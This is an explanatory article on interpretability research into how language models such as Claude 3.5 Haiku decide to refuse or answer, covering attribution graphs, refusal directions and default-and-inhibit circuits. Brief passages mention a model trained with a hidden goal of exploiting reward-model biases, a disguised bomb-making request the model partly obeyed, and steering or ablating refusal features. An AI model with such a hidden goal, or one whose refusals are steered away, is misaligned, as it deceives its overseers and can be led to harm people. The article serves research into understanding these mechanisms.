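# Default-and-inhibit circuits in language models: hallucination, refusal and entity recognition

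## Features, directions and attribution graphs

A default-and-inhibit circuit is a proposed arrangement inside a language model in which general context switches a response on and specific evidence switches it off. Three replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024, illustrate the idea. The model apologises and declines to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. It answers "Basketball" when asked the same about Michael Jordan. It refuses when asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The same kind of circuit could produce all three replies if the model refuses every request by default and a familiar name or a harmless purpose suppresses the refusal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a circuit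 of this kind for the first two replies. The evidence for the third is much weaker. How much weaker depends on what the tools for tracing circuits can measure, so this section describes those tools first.

### Inside a transformer

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces one new token at a time. Each token of the prompt enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at "Jordan" can also record that "Michael" came before it. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer then transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

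Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the update at layer *l* is

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

where *h* is the vector at one token position, *a* the output of the attention heads and *f* the output of the MLP sublayer. At any depth, then, the vector equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Components have no other channel between layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, so any effect of one component on a later one has to pass through the sum. Suppression is no exception: a component lowers the activity of a later one by adding a vector to which the later one responds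 negatively.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Researchers can use a single logit to study a whole decision. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues could study the choice to refuse by asking what raised the logit of "I".

### From neurons to features

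Examining a model's neurons one by one mostly fails to show what the model computes, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo the mixing. Its encoder converts a vector of activations (the numbers inside the model at some point) into a far longer list, nearly all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many active entries. Each entry in the list is a feature, which is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. People assign that meaning after training, based on the passages where the feature is most active.

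A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder but has a different task. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, whereas transcoders imitate what an MLP sublayer does to its input. This makes circuits easier to trace. Because an MLP sublayer is nonlinear, it is hard to work out cleanly how much one autoencoder feature influences another in a later layer. A transcoder replaces the sublayer, so the connection between two transcoder features can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

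The tool behind the Claude results is a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

activations at layer *l* = JumpReLU(*W*enc × residual stream at *l*)

rebuilt MLP output at layer *l* = sum, over all layers *k* up to *l*, of *W*dec(*k* → *l*) × activations at layer *k*

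*W*enc and *W*dec are the learned encoder and decoder weights, and JumpReLU passes on values above a threshold and sets those below it to zero. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it does not capture a fair share of what the MLP sublayers do.

Feature labels also need some caution. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but every candidate was active on only some. A label such as "unknown name" therefore usually covers a group of narrower features that a person has judged to be similar.

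### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered which other features and the output on a single prompt. To make one, researchers first build a replacement model, a copy of the original in which transcoder features replace the MLP neurons. On its own, the copy only roughly matches the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best replacement model for an 18-layer research model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence, and the two models agreed on the most likely next token about half the time.

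To match the original model more closely, researchers fit the copy to the single prompt under study. They measure the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns, so each head weights the tokens exactly as it did in the original run, and freeze the scaling factors that keep the vectors to a manageable size. The copy's output then matches the original exactly. Because the error nodes force this match, it is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

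Error nodes and frozen attention both leave gaps in the graph. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so its inputs can't be traced. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not find where the refusal features got their input. Frozen attention leaves out the computation that determines where heads attend. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph correctly links the predicted "Sally" to the earlier one, but it doesn't show why a head attended to that position.

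The raw graph has a node for each prompt token, active feature, error and candidate output, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step scores every node by its influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths, then keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the total influence. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. The score does not depend on the sign of an edge, so a strong suppressing connection is as likely to be kept as a strong promoting one. Researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. The diagrams in published work show these supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method good enough to replace the manual grouping.

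### What an edge means

The strength of an edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the source's activation on this prompt. The weight *w*(*s* → *t*) measures how well the vectors that the source adds to the residual stream line up with the pattern the target responds to, along every path that the frozen attention allows. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separates the two factors for the simplest path, which runs straight up the residual stream at one token. On that path, the activation changes with the input, while the weight is fixed once training ends.

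A feature's activation is never negative, so the sign of an edge out of a feature comes from the weight. A positive edge means the source raised the target's value on this prompt, and a negative edge means it lowered it. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph of their 18-layer model completing a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to basketball have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

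Edges into a feature add together, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a feature for declining to answer becomes active when its total input exceeds 1. A feature that is active in any conversation has activation 6 and a weight of 0.5 to the declining feature, so its edge is 6 × 0.5 = +3. On a prompt with a famous name, a feature for familiar names has activation 5 and a weight of −0.6, so its edge is 5 × −0.6 = −3. The inputs sum to 0, and the declining feature stays inactive. If the name is unknown instead, the familiar-name feature has activation 0, so its edge is 0 × −0.6 = 0 even though its weight has not changed. The total input is then +3, and the declining feature becomes active.

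The sign of an indirect effect is the product of the signs along its path. If the familiar-name feature suppresses the declining feature, and the declining feature lowers the logit of "Basketball", then the familiar-name feature indirectly raises that logit. By default, these graphs include only active features, so the graph for the famous-name prompt omits the feature that matters most, the declining feature, because it has been suppressed.

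### From graph to causal test

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test these hypotheses by intervening in the original model while it runs. Ablation removes a feature, direction or component, while steering increases or decreases its strength. If the graph represents the mechanism correctly, downstream features and the final output should change as its edges predict.

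Lindsey and colleagues demonstrated this on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features that promote the answer "Austin", with a separate path from the word "capital". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, but the features for naming a capital barely changed. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

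Some successful interventions are weaker evidence than others. When attention is frozen, a test of a direct edge between two features will almost always succeed, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Effects further downstream are more informative, especially those on the model's output. The strength of the intervention also matters, because setting a feature to zero often changes little. These studies therefore commonly set the feature to a negative multiple of its original value, a state the model may never reach without intervention.

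Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a respectable rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another and the measured effect of ablating the first. But they compared absolute sizes, so the result doesn't show how often a graph gets the sign right, which matters most for studying suppression. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes.

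Other groups can now run the same kind of test. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for building attribution graphs on models with public weights. Users can also set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

### Directions

Much of the work on refusal uses a cheaper method that needs no dictionary of features. A direction is a vector in the model's activation space whose size on an input tracks some property. To find one for refusal, researchers run the model on prompts it should refuse and on prompts it should answer, record the residual stream at the same layer and token position each time, and subtract the averages:

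*r* = mean(*x* on prompts to refuse) − mean(*x* on prompts to answer)

They then usually rescale *r* to length 1. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed such directions from just 32 prompts of each kind, using activations from near the point where the reply begins.

The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, *r* will partly be a chemistry direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by pairing each prompt to be refused with a minimally edited version that the model should answer, and averaging the differences within pairs at each layer. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity,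 which is 1 when the directions point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

Steering and ablation are both one-line operations on the residual stream *x*:

steering: *x*′ = *x* + *α* *r*

ablation: *x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

The product *x* · *r* is the amount of the direction *r* in *x*. If it is 3, ablation subtracts 3*r*, which removes that direction and leaves the rest of *x* unchanged. Steering with *α* = 5 raises the product from 3 to 8. Values of *α* can't be compared across models. Joad and colleagues used 100 for Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and 2.5 for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Too large a value makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so they tracked those refusals separately and used random directions as a control.

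Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Neither test shows what activated the direction. A refusal direction might be strong on a harmful prompt because something detected harm, or because nothing suppressed a refusal that was already active by default. Attribution graphs try to supply the evidence about upstream wiring needed to tell these cases apart.

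### Base models and chat models

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then finetune it on conversations and examples of wanted behaviour, which produces a chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model (hence "Instruct" or "it" in the names above). Papers don't always use "base model" in this sense. Joad and colleagues, for example, use it for a chat model that they have not steered.

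A model could learn to decline during either pretraining or finetuning. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. They suggest that a model learns many separate categories of harm during pretraining, and that finetuning then connects these to general features for harmful requests, which trigger the refusal. Developers seldom disclose how they trained a chat model to refuse, so it is hard to tell how much of its circuitry reflects one company's training method. Son and colleagues therefore examined three chat models as released and after giving each the same additional refusal training.

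## What a default-and-inhibit circuit is and how to test for one

A default-and-inhibit circuit has four parts. The default response is what the circuit produces when nothing specific stops it, such as activity in a feature that promotes "I apologize". The default drive is the input that keeps this response active, such as a feature that is active in any conversation between a user and an assistant. A suppressor is a feature that lowers the response when active, such as one that is active for familiar names. The competing answer pathway is the set of features that promote an answer. The model declines if the default response is stronger than the answer pathway, and answers if it is weaker.

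The answer pathway can be active even when the model knows nothing about the subject. For the question about Michael Jordan, Lindsey and colleagues found that the answer "Basketball" was supported partly by features for Jordan and partly by the word "sport", which activated features for naming any sport. The same question about an invented person also contains the word "sport", so the model will probably still name a sport if the default response fails.

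### A toy model

One formula is enough to describe how the parts interact:

*D* = max(0, *a*·*A* − *w*·*K*)

Here *D* is the strength of the default response, *A* is the amount of chat context and *K* is the evidence that the model knows the answer. The constants *a* and *w* set how strongly each input acts. The formula takes a maximum because a feature's activation cannot fall below zero. The numbers below are made up for illustration. Let *a* = 1, *w* = 1.5 and *A* = 1, and let the answer pathway have a constant score of 0.7.

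With no evidence of knowledge (*K* = 0), *D* is 1, which is above 0.7, so the model declines. At *K* = 0.4, *D* is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the model answers. It also answers at *K* = 1, where the sum is −0.5 and *D* is therefore 0. The switch comes at *K* = 0.2, so a fairly weak sign of knowledge is enough for the model to answer, even if that sign is wrong. A merely familiar name could raise *K* even though the model can't answer the question about it. Lindsey and colleagues propose that hallucinations arise this way.

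Researchers can measure the same contest in a real model. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, divide a model's vocabulary into tokens that begin a deferral, such as "I don't know", and all other tokens. They then compare the highest logit in each group before the model has produced any of its reply:

margin = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among declining tokens

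A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. In the toy model the margin is 0.7 − *D*, so it rises from −0.3 to 0.3 to 0.7 as *K* goes from 0 to 0.4 to 1. Across ten chat models, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered in its full reply in 97.6% of cases on average. But the margin is a poor guide to the mechanism, because a low margin could come from a strong default response or from a weak answer pathway.

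### Designs that produce the same replies

The main rival is a detector circuit, in which the response stays off until specific evidence switches it on. Let *U* be the evidence that a name is unfamiliar. A detector for unfamiliar names could then be

*D* = max(0, 1.5·*U* − 0.5)

where 0.5 is a threshold that *U* has to overcome. If unfamiliarity is simply the absence of familiarity, then *U* = 1 − *K*. Substituting gives 1.5·(1 − *K*) − 0.5 = 1 − 1.5·*K*, which is exactly the default circuit with *A* = 1. The two designs are then the same function, and no number of ordinary prompts can separate them. Showing that a feature for declining is active on unknown names and inactive on known ones therefore fits both.

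They come apart only where *U* and *K* do:

| Input | *K* | *U* | *D* in the default circuit | *D* in the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name | 0 | 1 | 1, declines | 1, declines |
| Partly familiar name | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4, answers | 0.4, answers |
| Familiar name | 1 | 0 | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Neither signal active | 0 | 0 | 1, declines | 0, answers |
| Both signals active | 1 | 1 | 0, answers | 1, declines |

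A request with no name and no factual question might produce the fourth row. A question that pairs a famous person with an invented one might produce the last row, if both signals reach the same token position. Such prompts are hard to construct with confidence because you can't tell from the wording alone which features will be active. Intervening in the model is often an easier way to create the missing combination.

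A model could also produce these replies without suppression. Suppose *D* stays at 0.5 on every prompt, while knowledge raises the answer score from 0.3 to 0.7. The model declines on unfamiliar names because the answer score is below *D*, and answers on familiar ones because it is above *D*. Removing the knowledge features would make this model decline, just as it would in a default-and-inhibit circuit. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure the activity of the response feature as well as the model's reply.

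Real circuits may also mix these designs. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku receive positive input from both general chat features and features for unfamiliar names. For a mixture like this, it makes more sense to ask how much of the response would remain without the unfamiliarity signal than which pure design is correct.

### Four tests

The toy formula leads to four predictions, each of which researchers can check in a real model.

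In a default-and-inhibit circuit, the response should be active on neutral inputs, where neither familiarity nor unfamiliarity is active. This test (fourth row of the table) is the most direct because a detector would leave the response inactive on these inputs.

A suppressor should have a negative effect on the response. In the formula, each unit of *K* lowers *D* by 1.5 until *D* reaches zero. A detector can also pass this test. If familiar-name features suppress an unfamiliar-name feature that drives the response, *K* lowers *D* indirectly. We then need to test whether the unfamiliar-name feature is itself active by default.

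In a default circuit, removing the suppressor should bring the response back. On a prompt with a familiar name, *K* is 1 and *D* is 0. Setting *K* to 0 returns *D* to 1 in the default circuit, without any added evidence that the name is unfamiliar. In the detector, *D* stays at 0 because *U* is still 0. This test is useful because it creates the neutral state, where *K* and *U* are both 0, in an otherwise ordinary prompt.

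If removing a suppressor doesn't bring the response back, that is less informative than if it does, because a model may have several suppressors. Suppose three of them each subtract 0.5 from a drive of 1. Removing one leaves 1 − 1 = 0, so the response does not return. Removing two leaves 0.5, which is still below the answer score of 0.7. The model declines only after all three are removed, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

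Finally, removing the default drive should abolish the response. With *A* = 0, *D* is 0 even for an unfamiliar name. But a detector that works only in conversations would behave in the same way. One example is

*D* = max(0, *A* + 1.5·*U* − 1.5)

which equals the earlier detector when *A* = 1 and never rises above zero when *A* = 0. So this test can identify what drives a default, but it can't establish that there is one. It can also fail on a genuine default. If the drive is a constant built into the model's weights, there is no chat feature whose removal would switch the response off.

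*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies similar tests to another apparent default, the answer "No" when a model is asked whether it detects an injected thought. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Google's Gemma3-27B, then asked the model that question. Features that promote the answer "No" were often most active when there was no injection, and stronger injections lowered their activity. The researchers then looked for suppressors, which are upstream features with negative weights to these "No" features. At one injection strength, ablating all the identified suppressors of the main "No" feature roughly doubled its activity, from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. Ablating only the top-ranked suppressors had a modest effect on how often the model reported an injection, as one would expect if the suppression comes from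 many weak features among the hundreds of thousands of candidates.

### Counting how often a default is active

The clearest example of a count on varied inputs involves a different kind of feature. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that its developers had deliberately trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. One of the model's features represented these biases. In ordinary text, this feature was active almost exclusively on passages about the biases or about the fictional study that described them.

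The team put 100 short questions and statements into chat format, and the feature was active on all 100. Without the format, it was active on only one of the same sentences, so the difference must come from the format. That sentence asked for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. The dictionary that supplied the feature was trained only on pretraining text, with no chat-formatted data, so its training can't have tied the feature to conversations.

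Five related features gave less uniform results. They were active on 100%, 19%, 68%, 92% and 100% of the chat prompts, and on 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% and 3% of the plain ones. So being active by default is a matter of degree, and the feature at 19% barely qualifies. After writing a poem, the model often added a rhyme about it, and inhibiting the five features together cut the probability of this from about 48% to about 12%. Lindsey and colleagues describe no suppressor for these features. The features are therefore good evidence that chat format alone can keep a feature active, but not a complete default-and-inhibit circuit.

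The same work reports no such count for the "can't answer" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues infer that these features are active by default because features active in most conversations have positive edges to them. They found those edges on a prompt about an invented person, which is not a neutral input. Each edge is also only one of the contributions that are summed to determine whether a feature activates. If chat context contributes 1 to a feature whose threshold is 1.5, the edge is positive but the feature stays inactive unless something else contributes as well. The edges therefore show that a default drive exists, but not that it is enough to activate the features.

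Repeating the count would be harder for the "can't answer" features. Almost any chat prompt would work for the reward-model features, because nothing is known to suppress them. The "can't answer" features are supposed to be inactive whenever the model recognises something it can answer, which covers most everyday requests. In the toy model, *D* is 0 on every prompt with *K* above about 0.67. A low count on everyday prompts would therefore be compatible with both a default and a detector. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to use prompts on which they had measured the suppressors and found them inactive, or ablate the suppressors on ordinary prompts.

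### Where attribution graphs fall short

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) states this rule formally. The graph for a familiar name therefore omits the suppressed response, and the graph for an unfamiliar name omits the suppressor, so neither graph shows the edge between the two features. Both features appear in the same graph only when suppression is incomplete, as at *K* = 0.4, where the edge would be −0.6.

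Ameisen and colleagues work around this by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented Michael Batkin. They find features that are active on at least one of the two prompts and add any that are missing from the graph. This works well when researchers already suspect which contrast matters, but it doesn't let them explore a circuit without a prior hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues also raise the possibility of a more automatic search for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, but they don't present it as a working method.

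Looking at connections across many prompts does not solve the problem. Many of the raw weights between features have no real function, so researchers need to filter them. Ameisen and colleagues do this with target-weighted expected residual attribution, which gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together. A suppressor that reliably silences its target is almost never active at the same time as that target, so this measure tends to discard the connection. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that the adjusted weights can differ considerably from the original ones and depend on the dataset used to count joint activity. Lindsey and colleagues used this measure to search for features upstream of Claude's harmful-request features, so their search was poorly suited to finding any features for benign requests that suppress refusal.

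Frozen attention can hide suppression too. A familiar name might weaken the default response by drawing attention away from the tokens that promote it. The graph would then show weaker support for the default response without showing that the name had caused this. Lindsey and colleagues ran into a related problem with a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. After Claude had begun to answer, they set features that mark the start of a new sentence to zero. With attention frozen, the model mostly switched to a direct refusal, but it kept complying when attention was allowed to respond to the change. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues described a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to include these interactions in attribution graphs. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku date from March 2025 and do not include them.

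These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from Anthropic's published cases, which come from the quarter or so of prompts where its researchers found the graphs satisfying. A circuit that works mainly through inactive features or changes in attention would probably be among the other three quarters, so the published cases are weak evidence of how common default-and-inhibit circuits are.

### Choosing a baseline

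Whether a response looks like a default also depends on what researchers compare it with. Many methods compare prompts that a model should answer with prompts that it should decline, which cancels whatever the two sets have in common. In the toy model, chat context adds 1 to *D* on every prompt, so it contributes nothing to the average difference between the sets. The refusal directions described earlier come from this kind of subtraction, so they leave out the default drive unless it is stronger in one set than in the other.

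The same applies to how Nguyen and colleagues assign roles to parts of a model. They attach an adjustable gate to each attention head and MLP sublayer, then train the gates to raise the answering margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. A component's role therefore depends on the difference between its contributions to the two kinds of question. For example, a head that adds 2 to the margin on answerable questions and 3 on unanswerable ones favours answering in both cases, but the training tends to close its gate, and a component whose gate stays closed counts as promoting abstention. A component that contributes equally to both kinds of question, as a constant default drive would, gets no consistent push from the training and would tend to drop out of the circuit. Finding a constant default drive requires another comparison, such as the same sentences with and without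 chat format.

Ablation also needs a baseline, which can be zero, the feature's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on some other prompt. Replacing a general chat feature's activation with its average over chat prompts would hardly change it, so the default response would persist and the drive would look irrelevant. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ablating a feature meant setting it to its value in a run without an injection. The injection had suppressed the "No" features, so ablating them increased their activation, and the share of trials in which the model reported an injection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to zero would presumably have raised that share.

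### One familiarity axis or two features

A sparse dictionary may also make one property look like two interacting features. Standard sparse autoencoders don't allow negative activations. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out that such an autoencoder must therefore split any property with two opposite ends, or lose one end. Their version keeps the activations largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative. In one example, a single feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman", where a standard dictionary might need two features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the two halves of a split property as mutually exclusive units.

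Familiarity could be such a property. If one direction in a model runs from unfamiliar to familiar, a standard dictionary may produce a known-name feature for one end and an unknown-name feature for the other. These would never be active together at the same layer and position, so they would resemble *U* and *K* in the toy model. A known-name feature in an early layer could also have a negative weight to an unknown-name feature in a later layer simply because their vectors point in opposite directions. Adding the first would still lower the second, but this would be weaker evidence of a separate suppressing mechanism, since both features would measure the same quantity. A cosine similarity close to −1 between their vectors would be a reason to suspect this.

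### Steering beyond the normal range

Strong steering can make a detector look like a default circuit. Give the toy detector a very weak negative connection from familiarity:

*D* = max(0, 1.5·*U* − 0.1·*K* − 0.5)

For a familiar name, *U* = 0 and *K* = 1, so *D* is 0. Setting *K* to 0 gives a sum of −0.5, so the response does not return and the circuit correctly fails the test. If a researcher instead steers *K* to −15, the sum becomes 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the model declines. The connection exists, but it is far too weak to suppress the response in normal operation.

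*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for routes that are inactive on natural inputs in a given context but become active and influence behaviour under an intervention. The risk of activating such pathways is considerable in the Claude experiments, because Lindsey and colleagues needed steering strengths that were quite high compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. An effect that appears when researchers set a suppressor to zero is better evidence of a default than one that appears only at a large negative multiple of the suppressor's original activation.

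Researchers can check how far an intervention has moved a model from its usual state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared activations in Gemma 3 before and after three kinds of intervention. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.99, and the activation vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length. Lengths varied about as much between ordinary trials. The same interventions at the next token position moved the activations by a similar amount but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the changes in confidence.

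Random controls serve a similar purpose. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested whether a steering result about rhyming in Claude carried over to four small open models. The most effective steering strength ranged from 1 to 25 across seven combinations of model, dictionary and rhyme. In three of the combinations, he also replaced the steered feature with random ones. The random features usually had their greatest effect at the same token position as the real feature, so the position alone was not evidence of a special mechanism. But in the two combinations where steering changed the generated text, the real feature's effect was two to five orders of magnitude larger than that of the best random one.

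Jacopin found that, in all seven combinations, the features he was supposedly suppressing were already inactive at the final token of the prompt, so the steering added a vector there without removing any activity. Before interpreting the removal of a suppressor, researchers should therefore confirm that it was active on that prompt and at that position.

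## The default of saying "I can't answer" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku names a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person, when it continues ordinary text, but declines to when a user asks in a chat. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When they asked in chat format which sport he plays and requested a one-word answer, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

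Lindsey and colleagues trace the difference to the two stages of training. A sentence that begins like the first prompt nearly always ends with a sport, so pretraining rewards a plausible guess even when the name is new to the model. Finetuning then discourages such guesses when the model writes as the assistant. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for a circuit that suppresses the guess. But the two prompts differ in wording as well as format, so comparing them can't establish that the chat format itself makes the model decline.

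### Two pathways on the Batkin prompt

The attribution graph for the chat prompt traces back from "I", the first token of the apology. Two pathways compete to determine this token. In one, features related to sports activate features that promote naming a sport, while in the other, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. The second pathway prevails, and Lindsey and colleagues report a probability of 99.7% for "I" and 0.01% for chess, the highest-ranked sport.

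The name "can't answer" comes from the passages in which these features are active. In some, the assistant says it has too little information to respond. In others, it corrects or questions something the user has assumed. Both descriptions fit a question about a man who doesn't exist, so the Batkin prompt can't show which one the features respond to.

The "can't answer" features receive positive input from two groups. The first is active in almost any conversation between a human and an assistant. The second consists of unknown-name features, which receive input from the pieces of the name ("Michael", "Bat" and "kin") and from a general feature for first names.

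Lindsey and colleagues call these "unknown name" features because of their place in the circuit, but in the passages used to interpret them, the features are active on last names in general. The label is reasonable, since the group was far less active on "Michael Jordan" than on "Michael Batkin", but the evidence for it comes from the same few prompts as the evidence for the circuit.

### One default on top of another

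The graph suggests two defaults, with the lower one feeding the upper one. The lower default is to treat any name as unfamiliar, so a first and last name are enough to activate the unknown-name features unless the model recognises the person. The upper default is to treat any question in a chat as unanswerable. General chat features drive this default directly, and an unfamiliar name strengthens it.

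The toy model from the previous section needs a second line to represent this. Let *G* be 1 if the prompt contains a name and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be the activity of the unknown-name features. With invented weights,

*N* = max(0, *G* − 1.5·*K*)

*D* = max(0, 0.6·*A* + 0.4·*N* − 1.5·*K*)

As before, *A* is the amount of chat context, *K* is the evidence that the model knows the answer, and *D* is the strength of the default response. For an unknown name in a chat, *N* is 1 and *D* is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. For a famous name, *K* is 1, and *N* and *D* are 0.

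Stacking the defaults makes suppression more effective, because a familiar name lowers the default response directly and also weakens one of the inputs that support it. While *N* and *D* are both above zero, each unit of *K* lowers *D* by 1.5 directly and by another 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 through *N*.

The graph doesn't show how the drive divides between the two inputs, which determines whether the model is cautious about every question or mainly about unfamiliar names. Suppose a question contains no name and the model has no evidence that it knows the answer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, *D* is 0.6, which is below the answer score of 0.7 used earlier, so the model would guess. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it would decline. Lindsey and colleagues describe the "can't answer" features as active by default for any chat prompt, but they don't report this division.

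### The Jordan prompt

If the default is always active, something must switch it off when the model knows the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that features for familiar people and topics do this, and tested the idea by asking the same question about Michael Jordan. The model answered "Basketball" with a probability of 99.9%. The unknown-name and "can't answer" feature groups were each at most 10% as active as they were on the Batkin prompt.

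In the graph, the "can't answer" features receive negative edges from features specific to Michael Jordan and from known-answer and known-entity features, which are active when a user asks the assistant about people or things it is likely to know. The Jordan features also activate the known-answer and known-entity features, so they suppress the default both directly and through these more general features. Attribution graphs normally leave out inactive features, but some of the "can't answer" features remained weakly active on this prompt, so the graph could include them.

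The general known-answer group was also partly active on the Batkin prompt. According to figures from Lindsey and colleagues, it was at 28% of its activity on the Jordan prompt, and the model still declined almost every time. A little activity in this suppressor is evidently not enough to make the model answer.

What the known-answer features measure is less clear. In the graph, recognizing Michael Jordan activates them, and no path runs to them from the recalled fact that he played basketball. They might therefore track whether the model is familiar with a person, which usually, but not always, coincides with knowing the answer. Lindsey and colleagues note that the features also seem to cover more than named people and things, and leave open how the model determines that it knows an answer. The difference between familiarity and knowledge matters for hallucination, as illustrated by their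 example of a paper wrongly attributed to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

### What happened when the researchers intervened

Lindsey and colleagues steered each of the three groups of features on both prompts. The strengths below are multiples of the features' ordinary activation, and negative strengths push the features below zero.

| Prompt | Group and strength | Most likely replies |
|---|---|---|
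| Batkin | No intervention | Start of an apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known-answer, +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, start of a refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer", −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | Unknown-name, −20× | Chess 88%, soccer 2%, hockey 2% |
| Jordan | No intervention | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known-answer, −20× | Replies such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified" 91% |
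| Jordan | "Can't answer", +20× | Start of a refusal 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | Unknown-name, +20× | Basketball 99% |

The best single piece of evidence for suppression comes from promoting the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt. The activity of the unknown-name and "can't answer" groups fell to about a third of its original level or lower, and the model named a sport for a man it had no information about. "I" was about 10,000 times as probable as "Chess" before the intervention, but "Chess" was nearly six times as probable as "I" afterwards. The difference between their logits changed by about 11, and the intervention needed the lowest strength of any in the table.

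Chess ranked first in all three interventions on the Batkin prompt, although Lindsey and colleagues call the resulting choice of sport seemingly random. It was also the most likely sport before any intervention, at 0.01%. The pathway towards naming a sport therefore seems to have been biased towards chess even when the model apologised instead of answering. This fits the competition between declining and answering described earlier.

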